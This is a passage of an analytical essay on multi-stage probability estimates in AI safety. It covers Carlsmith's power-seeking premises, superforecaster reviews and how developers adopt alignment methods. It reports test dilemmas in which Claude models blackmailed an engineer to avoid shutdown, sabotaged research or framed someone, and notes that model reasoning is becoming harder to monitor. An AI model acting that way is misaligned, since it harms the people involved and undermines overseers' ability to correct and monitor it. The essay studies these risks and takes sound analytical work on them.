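Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that ten multiplied probabilities are "almost fated to produce low odds". They defended their probabilities by pointing out that conditioning had changed some of them a lot. For instance, they expected chip factories to be built much faster, and the risk of war to be higher, in a world on track for AGI than in general. Their 41% estimate for 2100 was meant to show that the framework can also produce a high number. It does, but almost every factor is easier to satisfy by the later date, so the estimate cannot show that the 2043 figures are right.

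In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one critic called the case "unnecessarily conjunctive". The critic compared it to calculating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean, and getting 1 in 32 by assuming that each quantity must exceed its own mean. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value can make up for a low one. Similarly, better algorithms could make up for slow progress in chips. Sanders replied that the factors were conditional probabilities. Conditional probabilities account for correlation between the factors, but they don't address the critic's point that some factors may not be required.

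Another critic argued that if the first five events have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, they would probably happen just before the deadline if they happened at all, leaving little time for anything to derail them. Sanders replied that the last five factors covered derailments along the way. He accepted that the estimate of the risk from a war over Taiwan might be too high, because it relied on today's concentration of chip production there, while an earlier factor had assumed that production would expand massively.

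The second critic then added three events that could speed up AI, such as an international race, and gave each a 5% chance. If any one of them were enough, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events. But the three 5% figures were invented, and adding them raised the forecast more than thirtyfold, which shows how a list of alternative routes can mislead.

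By late 2026 the software factors look too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated slow progress in driving and radiology as a warning about AI in general. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the 60% for algorithms should be much higher. The evidence on the 40% for learning is less clear, because AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer quickly. That estimate was mostly about skills that need slow practice in the real world, such as baking a hundred soufflés and improving the recipe after each one.

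The 16% estimate for running costs has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated from the human brain that a human-level AGI would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023, so costs had to fall by a factor of at least 100,000. They expected better hardware to cut costs by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold per year. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of 100,000 in just over three years. The rate applies to abilities that models already have, and it may not continue, but current models do skilled work for far less than $250,000 an hour.

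The risk of deliberate delay, on the other hand, looks at least as real as it did in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies that calls for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of development. None of this settles the forecast, which has about 16 years left and very demanding criteria.

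The table's structure limits the result even when a forecaster raises some of the estimates. Raising the probabilities for algorithms to 90%, learning to 70% and running costs to 70% gives a total of 4.6%. Even if those three and chip production were certain, the robots and the five derailments would limit the total to 23%. That limit may be correct, but only if the forecaster has also reconsidered the remaining probabilities for a world in which AI has already advanced that far.

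### Lists written by a rival

In a comparison of agendas, splitting a rival agenda's chain into more stages lowers its score. A critic of theory might divide it into eight stages, each with a probability of 0.7, for a total of 0.06, and divide applied work into only three such stages, for a total of 0.34. Nearly all of that sixfold gap could come from the number of stages. A supporter of theory can do the same to applied work, and can also raise theory's score by listing alternative routes to success. This can happen without dishonesty, because people see the obstacles to a rival's agenda more easily than the obstacles to their own.

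The comparison that exposed Silver's error can also be made before any results are in. Suppose a critic gives each of theory's six links a probability of 0.5. The critic should then imagine that researchers have found a correct theory of agents, derived the conditions for alignment, shown that real systems fit the theory, and turned it into a working training procedure. The critic's numbers then imply a 0.25 chance that developers adopt the procedure and keep it. If that seems too low to the critic, the original probabilities were not conditioned on the earlier successes. If it seems right, the critic should be able to give a reason, such as a high alignment tax. Forecasts for applied work need the same check, in which the critic imagines that the method has already been proven on more capable models. A supporter who lists alternative routes should instead ask how likely the last route is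 to work if all the others have failed.

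## Expert estimates of Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented multi-stage estimate in AI safety is of the risk of catastrophe rather than an agenda's success, but it multiplies conditional probabilities in the same way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises. More than 30 other people have since given their own probabilities for some or all of the premises, which shows how the method works when different people use it.

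The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and their model of the world includes what power over people would let them do. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column comes from a later review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

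| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
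| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith treated these figures as tentative, and his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

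In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new estimates for the individual premises. One possible reason appears in his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares argued that few AI failures would do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and was considering changing the fifth premise to reflect a closer link with the fourth. If his other estimates stayed the same, his estimate for the fifth premise would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for the total to reach 10%.

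Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 and described himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as "substantially more worried" about misalignment than the median view there. AI progress since 2021 has made his 65% estimate for the first premise look low. Treating that premise as certain would raise the original product of the six estimates from 5% to 8%.

### The superforecasters' review

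Carlsmith had warned that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for concern about it. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for an outside review. Twenty-one superforecasters first wrote reviews and forecasts on their own. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a final update in May 2023. The table shows the medians of everyone's last answers, as published in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

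Almost all the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters is about what happens after a trillion-dollar failure. Multiplying the estimates for the first four premises gives a 14% chance of such a failure on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought that people would very probably regain control, while Carlsmith put the chance that they would not at 40%. The sixth premise adds to the gap, but Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill may not help much. Using his 95% for that premise would raise the product of the superforecasters' estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

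Their forecast for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their median forecasts for the individual premises. It was also twice the 0.5% that those medians imply for the first five premises, even though all six premises cannot be more likely to hold than the first five.

This gap could reflect the bias Yudkowsky described, but medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose there are two premises and three forecasters. One answers 20% and 90%, another 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%.

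In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. This is not directly comparable with their 1% estimate, which includes the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Dividing the 1% by the 80% for the first premise gives about 1.3%, which is a closer comparison. Unlike the 1.3%, the 6% covers another 130 years and catastrophes that do not need all six premises. AGI also seems to have been a more demanding condition than APS systems, since the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance.

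### Two estimates from the same person

Good Judgment asked each superforecaster whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from directly estimating the probability that all six premises are true, and in which direction. The gap between 0.2% and 1% suggests that direct estimates tended to be higher, but the medians aren't enough to establish this. Individuals' comparisons of their own answers are more useful, and three of the experts who had reviewed the report earlier published one.

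Ben Garfinkel's estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.4%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel expressed surprise at how small this was, having expected closer to a couple of per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65% and cited the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason for the difference. Soares had reached 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and predicted that using six premises would give a lower number, which it did, at 69%.

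All three differences are in the same direction. But Kokotajlo and Soares already believed in the bias, which partly explains their results. Garfinkel's surprise is better evidence because it came from someone who doubted much of the argument for AI risk, although Garfinkel only said that some downward bias was possible. The differences also don't show which estimate was wrong. People betting on several events in a row tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen, so Garfinkel's expectation of a couple of per cent could have been too high.

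### One outlook behind many answers

Reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others. A LessWrong contributor found that 13 of the 15 pairs of premises were positively correlated across the reviewers' answers. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin tosses, there would be a 0.4% chance of two or fewer negatives, but they are not independent because the same few people supplied all the answers. The contributor questioned whether they would have included the opposite result, and advised readers to put almost no trust in this one.

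Ten reviewers, including Soares, gave an estimate for every premise. The correlations below compare the reviewers' rankings, from lowest estimate to highest, on each pair of premises. A correlation of 1 means the reviewers are in the same order on both premises, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation.

| | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
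|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Incentives | | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Alignment difficulty | | | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| High-impact failures | | | | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Disempowerment | | | | | 0.42 |

With only ten people, the smaller coefficients mean little. The two largest are for the pairs of premises that the LessWrong contributor had picked out. A possible explanation is that each reviewer applies a general outlook to several premises. For example, someone who expects abrupt jumps in AI ability will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that a failure would end in disempowerment. Someone who thinks incentives usually outweigh caution will expect companies to build APS systems and also to deploy them carelessly.

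Carlsmith's replies to Soares support this explanation. He saw no reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he could find was between people's beliefs about these questions, since evidence that Yudkowsky is right about one is a reason to trust him on the others.

A reviewer with a firm outlook can give high probabilities to all six premises without being inconsistent, so none of this shows that any reviewer made a mistake. But suppose a reader doesn't know which reviewer to believe and considers each of the ten equally likely to be right. Under that assumption, the correct figure is 17%, which comes from multiplying each reviewer's six answers and then averaging the ten products. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying the six averages gives 7.6%.

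The fifth premise shows where the difference comes from. The reviewers' average for it is 57%. But if the first four premises have come true, the reviewers who expected them deserve more weight. Those reviewers also tend to expect disempowerment, so the weighted average is 81%. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of a favourable and an unfavourable world, with reviewers in place of worlds. The 17% is a poor estimate of the risk, because Soares and Kokotajlo account for two-thirds of it and nobody chose the ten reviewers as a representative sample. But it does show how large an error can result from averaging the experts' estimates separately for each premise.

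An analyst who collects expert estimates for each step of an agenda would face the same problem. Experts may give high probabilities to every step of applied work if they think deep learning can be understood through experiments, and low ones if they doubt it. The analyst should therefore multiply each expert's probabilities together before averaging the results across experts.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

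Soares thought the structure of Carlsmith's report had largely determined its answer. If a forecaster puts every step near 50%, multiplying six steps gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives about 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-premise version in an appendix. He gave 65% for APS systems becoming feasible, 35% for aligned systems being harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20% for catastrophe, which again gives about 5%. If the number of steps had determined the answer, halving the steps should have multiplied the result by eight. But Carlsmith already knew his six-premise answer and had tried to make the two versions consistent, so their agreement is a weak defence.

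The appendix also restates the premises as reasons why things will be fine, and arrives at a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Carlsmith meant this to counter the habit of giving low probabilities to any claim to seem sceptical. Soares replied that it did not address the number of steps, because humanity still escapes if any one of the six premises fails. A 50% probability for each premise would therefore give a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

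Soares's remedy was to write survival as a chain of requirements too. His example had three: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not Soares's own estimates, but they show that the same attempt at modesty can make survival look unlikely too.

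Eli Lifland, another reviewer, had a related complaint: he wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a "win condition", a position in which nobody would deploy a system that seeks power. The term comes from board games, where it means a position from which a player is fairly confident of winning. The report's wording encourages readers to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would cause a disaster, but safety may require every developer to avoid causing one. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%. Carlsmith agreed that a win condition might be necessary and that the report could have stressed this more. But he thought that forecasting good outcomes in general would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned AI.

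Carlsmith's main answer to Soares was that some outcomes require many things to happen. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, the right response is to estimate each part separately. Combining the parts into a single premise, or guessing the total probability directly, can hide how much has to happen. A good breakdown also makes a common cause its own premise. In Silver's forecast, that premise could have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

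He also doubted that Soares's three requirements were necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community if the problem is easy. Suppose survival is certain if all three requirements hold and has a 30% chance otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46%, about double the figure in Soares's example.

Carlsmith has the better case on the choice of premises. His last three are close to what any catastrophe of this kind must involve, while Soares's conditions would make survival more likely but aren't necessary for it. Carlsmith's probabilities could still be too low, and Soares's most specific objections were about the numbers. For example, he expected society to waste any warning from an early AI failure, as he thought it had wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Writing out the survival chain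 is useful even so, because a forecaster then has to reconcile two answers. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival has to find the wrong figure or the unnecessary condition.

### Applying this to an agenda

The six-link theory chain and the five-link training chain are both set up so that an agenda succeeds only if every link holds. A reviewer who gives even odds at each link gets a 1.6% chance of success for theory and 3.1% for training. For training, the same reviewer could instead list the steps that failure requires. Perhaps the improvement must fail to carry over to stronger models, the developer's tests must miss this, and nobody must repair the damage in time. Even odds at each of these steps give a 12.5% chance of failure, which would mean an 87.5% chance of success.

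The two answers cannot both be right. The second is too optimistic because it omits other ways to fail, such as a developer refusing to accept the alignment tax. The first may be too pessimistic because it treats a method's failure to carry over as permanent, when researchers might notice and fix it. Comparing the two lists reveals both gaps. A fair comparison of agendas requires doing this for each one, since a critic could otherwise write one agenda as a chain to success and the other as a chain to failure.

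The choice can also change which agenda should get the next grant. Suppose one agenda, Training, is meant to make models safe, and another, Monitoring, is meant to catch unsafe models in use. Training has a 0.6 chance of failing, Monitoring has an independent 0.2 chance, and a grant could reduce either chance by 0.05.

| | Disaster only if both fail | Disaster if either fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a grant | 0.12 | 0.68 |
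| Reduction from a grant to Training | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Reduction from a grant to Monitoring | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If Monitoring can stop an unsafe model by itself, it is a backup, and the grant does more good there. If developers need Monitoring to find out what training got wrong but cannot use it to contain a model that is already unsafe, it is a requirement, and the grant should go to Training. The chances of failure are identical in both columns, so an analyst with perfect estimates of them would still need to know whether one agenda can make up for the other's failure.

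## Which alignment methods developers have adopted

Researchers can partly check their estimates of whether developers will adopt an alignment method against experience. Developers have sold AI systems for years and publish some of what they do to make them safe, so there is a record of which methods reached products. Researchers can't yet check most of the other probabilities in an impact chain this way, because nobody has aligned a system that people can no longer supervise.

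Lasting adoption, which the earlier calculations treated as one link, combines three events:

- One developer uses the method in a product.
- All the leading developers use it.
- They keep it when it becomes costly.

Suppose the conditional probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance of lasting adoption is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. Once one developer has used the method in a product, the chance rises only to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so that first use should hardly change the estimate.

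### Learning from human feedback

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the longest record of adoption. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how it reached products. Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing three proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. They were Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people to rate outputs. But all three researchers took up engineering work on RLHF. That work began with simple behaviours in toy environments, moved on to language models and culminated in OpenAI's InstructGPT. ChatGPT then combined techniques from InstructGPT with much of the code of WebGPT, a model that could browse the web.

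OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI had to pay the raters, but the model they preferred was also much cheaper to run, so RLHF had something close to a negative alignment tax. Any company selling a chatbot would want such a method, whether or not it cared about safety, and RLHF became standard across the industry.

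Developers are not known to have used debate or iterated amplification to train a leading product, although the same few people proposed these methods and worked on RLHF. This fits the view that developers adopt methods that improve the product. It is also consistent with Dung and Mai's table, which lists the alignment tax as a failure mode for iterated amplification but not for RLHF.

The absence of the other two methods from products doesn't show that developers rejected them. The chance of adoption in an impact chain is conditional on the research having succeeded, and nobody has shown that either method works well enough on a leading model. Ngo broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that iterated amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between its AI subagents. If they are right, it failed at the research stage, and its absence from products is little evidence about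 whether developers would adopt a version that worked.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a written account of how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed this training after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent the shutdown. The paper attributes the misbehavior mostly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

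They tried several sets of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
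| The same kind of dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled them. Its quality mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

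Before it learned this, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. In experiments, direct training similarly improved test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

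Anthropic had therefore adopted a method before it knew how far the improvement carried over. In the training chain, link 3 (the improvement carries over) precedes link 4 (developers adopt the method), but real developers often have to decide on adoption first. How strongly adoption indicates that a method carries over depends on how well developers can tell good methods from bad ones. Suppose that 30% of candidate methods carry over to new situations. If developers adopt 80% of candidates whether or not they carry over, adoption is no evidence that a method does. If they adopt 80% of those that carry over but only 40% of those that don't, the share of adopted methods that carry over rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28) = 46%.

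Every production Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards has used the better methods. These include training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. The methods needed little data, and one helpful change only added descriptions of unneeded tools to existing training tasks. The experiments measured safety, not commercial value, but a company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to stop them from blackmailing people.

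This record covers only one developer, Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies can use similar techniques, but they warn that details of Anthropic's training may matter and list replication elsewhere as future work. They also lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale with model size. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training data generalises much better than other data, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Both treat generalisation as an open problem even though Anthropic has already adopted these methods, so an analyst can't treat adoption as proof of effectiveness.

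The last step in the chain requires developers to keep using a method. The Claude case also complicates this step, because Anthropic improved its models by replacing a method it had already adopted. The protection has to last, but a developer may have to change methods to preserve it.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully. According to Lindsey, it has moved over the past year towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

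Anthropic now uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including ones in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and wants to use it to catch misbehaviour during training and in deployment. Examining a finished model doesn't make it less capable, so the alignment tax is mainly specialist staff and time, plus any delay if the examination finds a problem. The examination improves the product only if the developer fixes what it finds.

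Developers have had a substitute that takes fewer resources: reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This substitute is becoming less effective. Lindsey cites the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers can therefore become more likely to adopt a method as models improve, even if it takes the same resources to use, because the alternatives become less effective.

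Developers use only part of the interpretability agenda. Neither team has achieved the complete understanding it once aimed for, and both have turned to more modest goals. An analyst who used this record to estimate the chance that developers will adopt full reverse-engineering would be crediting that agenda with the success of a different one.

### When an adopted method speeds up AI

An alignment method may not make the world safer even if it works and everyone uses it. In August 2026 Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argued that alignment researchers had played a major part in speeding up AI development, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

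RLHF is the main example of an alignment method that developers have adopted. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who wanted only to make AI more capable would have done nearly the same work on it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because alignment research needed models strong enough to discuss human values. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the WebGPT project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. These projects led to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

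Christiano has replied that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT, since training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Ngo responds with the InstructGPT result, and believes OpenAI had already trained the larger model in that comparison on example answers. That would make the result strong evidence against Christiano's claim. But if the larger model was plain GPT-3, it had no such training and the comparison doesn't test the claim. Ngo also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had not had RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers.

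Christiano also argues that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that developers could suddenly exploit later. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then have been faster and more abrupt. Ngo objects that earlier progress normally allows more progress later. Safety researchers have also used the overhang argument to defend speeding up one input to AI after another, each time assuming that some other input would limit the pace. That assumption fails if they speed up all the inputs.

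Some readers of Ngo's posts questioned his comparison. Capabilities may have been easier to advance than alignment, in which case AI companies would have advanced them anyway, perhaps with less safety research alongside. Ngo doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power. There is good evidence that RLHF made AI more useful, but much weaker evidence that the world would be safer without it.

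A method that makes products better is easier to adopt but also more likely to speed up AI, so a high chance of adoption may come with a lower value of success. Suppose a method lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points for any given arrival date of dangerous AI, and each year of earlier arrival raises it by 1 point. The method does harm on balance if it brings that date forward by more than two years. An analyst who counts an agenda's negative alignment tax in its favor should also check whether the agenda would speed up AI.

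The objection applies to theory too. Several readers pointed out that a real scientific understanding of intelligence would also help people build more capable AI. Ngo expects such work to help alignment more than capabilities, but admits that the argument for this still has a gap.

### Methods missing from the record

The table summarises the public record for each method.

| | One developer uses it | All leading developers use it | Kept when costly | Effect on the product |
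|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes | yes | not tested | large improvement |
| Training on a constitution | yes (Anthropic) | not established | not tested | safer behaviour in tests |
| Interpretability | yes (Anthropic) | not established | not tested | little direct effect |
| Debate | no known case | no | – | unknown |
| Iterated amplification | no known case | no | – | unknown |

The record supports an opposing view, that finding an effective method is nearly all of the difficulty. It includes no case of developers refusing to use a method that clearly worked on leading models. Anthropic moved its better training methods into products quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests that fixes for failures that are easy to measure may also need little compute. Each experiment trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the best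 methods largely preserved its general abilities and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. On this view, the hard problem is aligning future systems that people can't check, as described in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If someone solved it, every developer would want the solution, so adoption would be close to certain for every agenda and wouldn't affect how they compare.

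Most of the difficulty could well lie in the research rather than in adoption. If an agenda's research has a 0.05 chance of success and its adoption chance is 0.9, the total is 0.045. Making adoption certain would raise the total only to 0.05, while doubling the research chance would raise it to 0.09. But we can't infer a 0.9 adoption chance for a costly method from the record, because the "kept when costly" column has no successes or failures.

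Adopted methods are also a selected sample. Suppose researchers find 100 working methods, half of them cheap and half costly, and developers adopt 40 of the cheap ones and 5 of the costly ones. Developers have then turned down 55 methods, including 90% of the costly ones. Someone who looks only at finished products sees the 45 adopted methods and none of the rejected ones, and may conclude that working methods get adopted.

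Selection can start before a developer makes any decision. Researchers who want their work to be useful may leave an agenda early if they doubt that developers would adopt a costly method, so nobody finds out whether the method works. The agenda then appears to have failed at the research step, when it stopped because of doubts about adoption. This makes the opposing view look better supported than it is. It may explain part of the history of debate and iterated amplification, but the record also fits a simpler explanation, that both were harder to make work.

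### Paying for safety under competition

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

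Starting one training run six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

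Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126 days. The estimated delays are small because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so their agreement that the gains are modest is not independent confirmation.

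These decisions don't help every agenda equally. Six weeks may be long enough to build and test a new set of training data, but it is only about 2% of a five-year theory programme. A delay of 2 or 3 days in dangerous capabilities would help neither much. The reassigned staff could matter more, but they come from teams that train and run models, so their skills probably suit training methods better than mathematics.

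The delay also indicates how large an alignment tax Anthropic will accept. Suppose, as a simple model, that a developer accepts any effective method that delays it by up to six weeks and rejects any that takes longer. Adoption would then not affect a comparison between methods that take two and five weeks, but it would decide a comparison between either of them and a method that takes a year. The limit could be higher than six weeks, because Anthropic chose a delay of at least that long and nobody knows what it would have done for a method that clearly needed longer. The limit could be lower at a company with a smaller lead or less concern about safety.

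When one company adopts a practice, its rivals may not follow. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement mentioned earlier, wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei believes that good practices can spread anyway through what he calls a Race to the Top. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, and those companies soon become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that recruits may name a practice only to fit in. CA23 (2026), a critic of Anthropic, writes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

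This mechanism favours practices that recruits can see and value, which may not be the most effective. It is also more likely to spread a practice that requires little sacrifice than one that would make a rival fall behind in the race. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz finds that it only sometimes makes such sacrifices. Neither gives an example of an alignment method that several companies have kept despite having to make such sacrifices.

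Regulation could change this. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Like the binding safety standard considered earlier, this rule would make a method's cost matter less, although foreign competitors could remain a problem. It would still favour methods whose results a regulator can test.

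Every agenda needs developers to adopt its methods, but adoption is probably not equally likely for all of them. The record so far suggests that cheap methods that improve the product have an advantage, though it doesn't reliably show how much the odds differ between any two agendas. It also doesn't imply that theoretical work will always be at a disadvantage. Ngo hopes to use agent foundations to align the neural networks that companies would build anyway, instead of designing a new kind of AI from scratch. If that worked, developers could keep their existing systems, and a method derived from theory might cost them no more than another round of training.

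## A funder's written comparison of two agendas

Funders rarely publish the probabilities behind their choices between research agendas. Daniel Dewey did so in 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, he compared part of MIRI's theoretical programme with a more applied alternative and gave rough figures for his main judgements.

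The review followed a difficult grant decision. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight academics to help assess five results that MIRI considered among its best. They mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out. The total output seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead.

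Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could make AI safer. He published his conclusions the next year and warned that some of them were very likely wrong.

### The two agendas

Highly reliable agent design is MIRI's attempt to describe the basic parts of reasoning and decision-making completely and from clear principles. Dewey lists four problems that it covers:

- how an AI system should learn about a world that contains the system itself
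- how it should make decisions when other agents can predict it or are copies of it
- how it should assign probabilities to statements that it could in principle prove or disprove, but only with too much computation
- how it can reason reliably about a similar but more powerful system without simulating it

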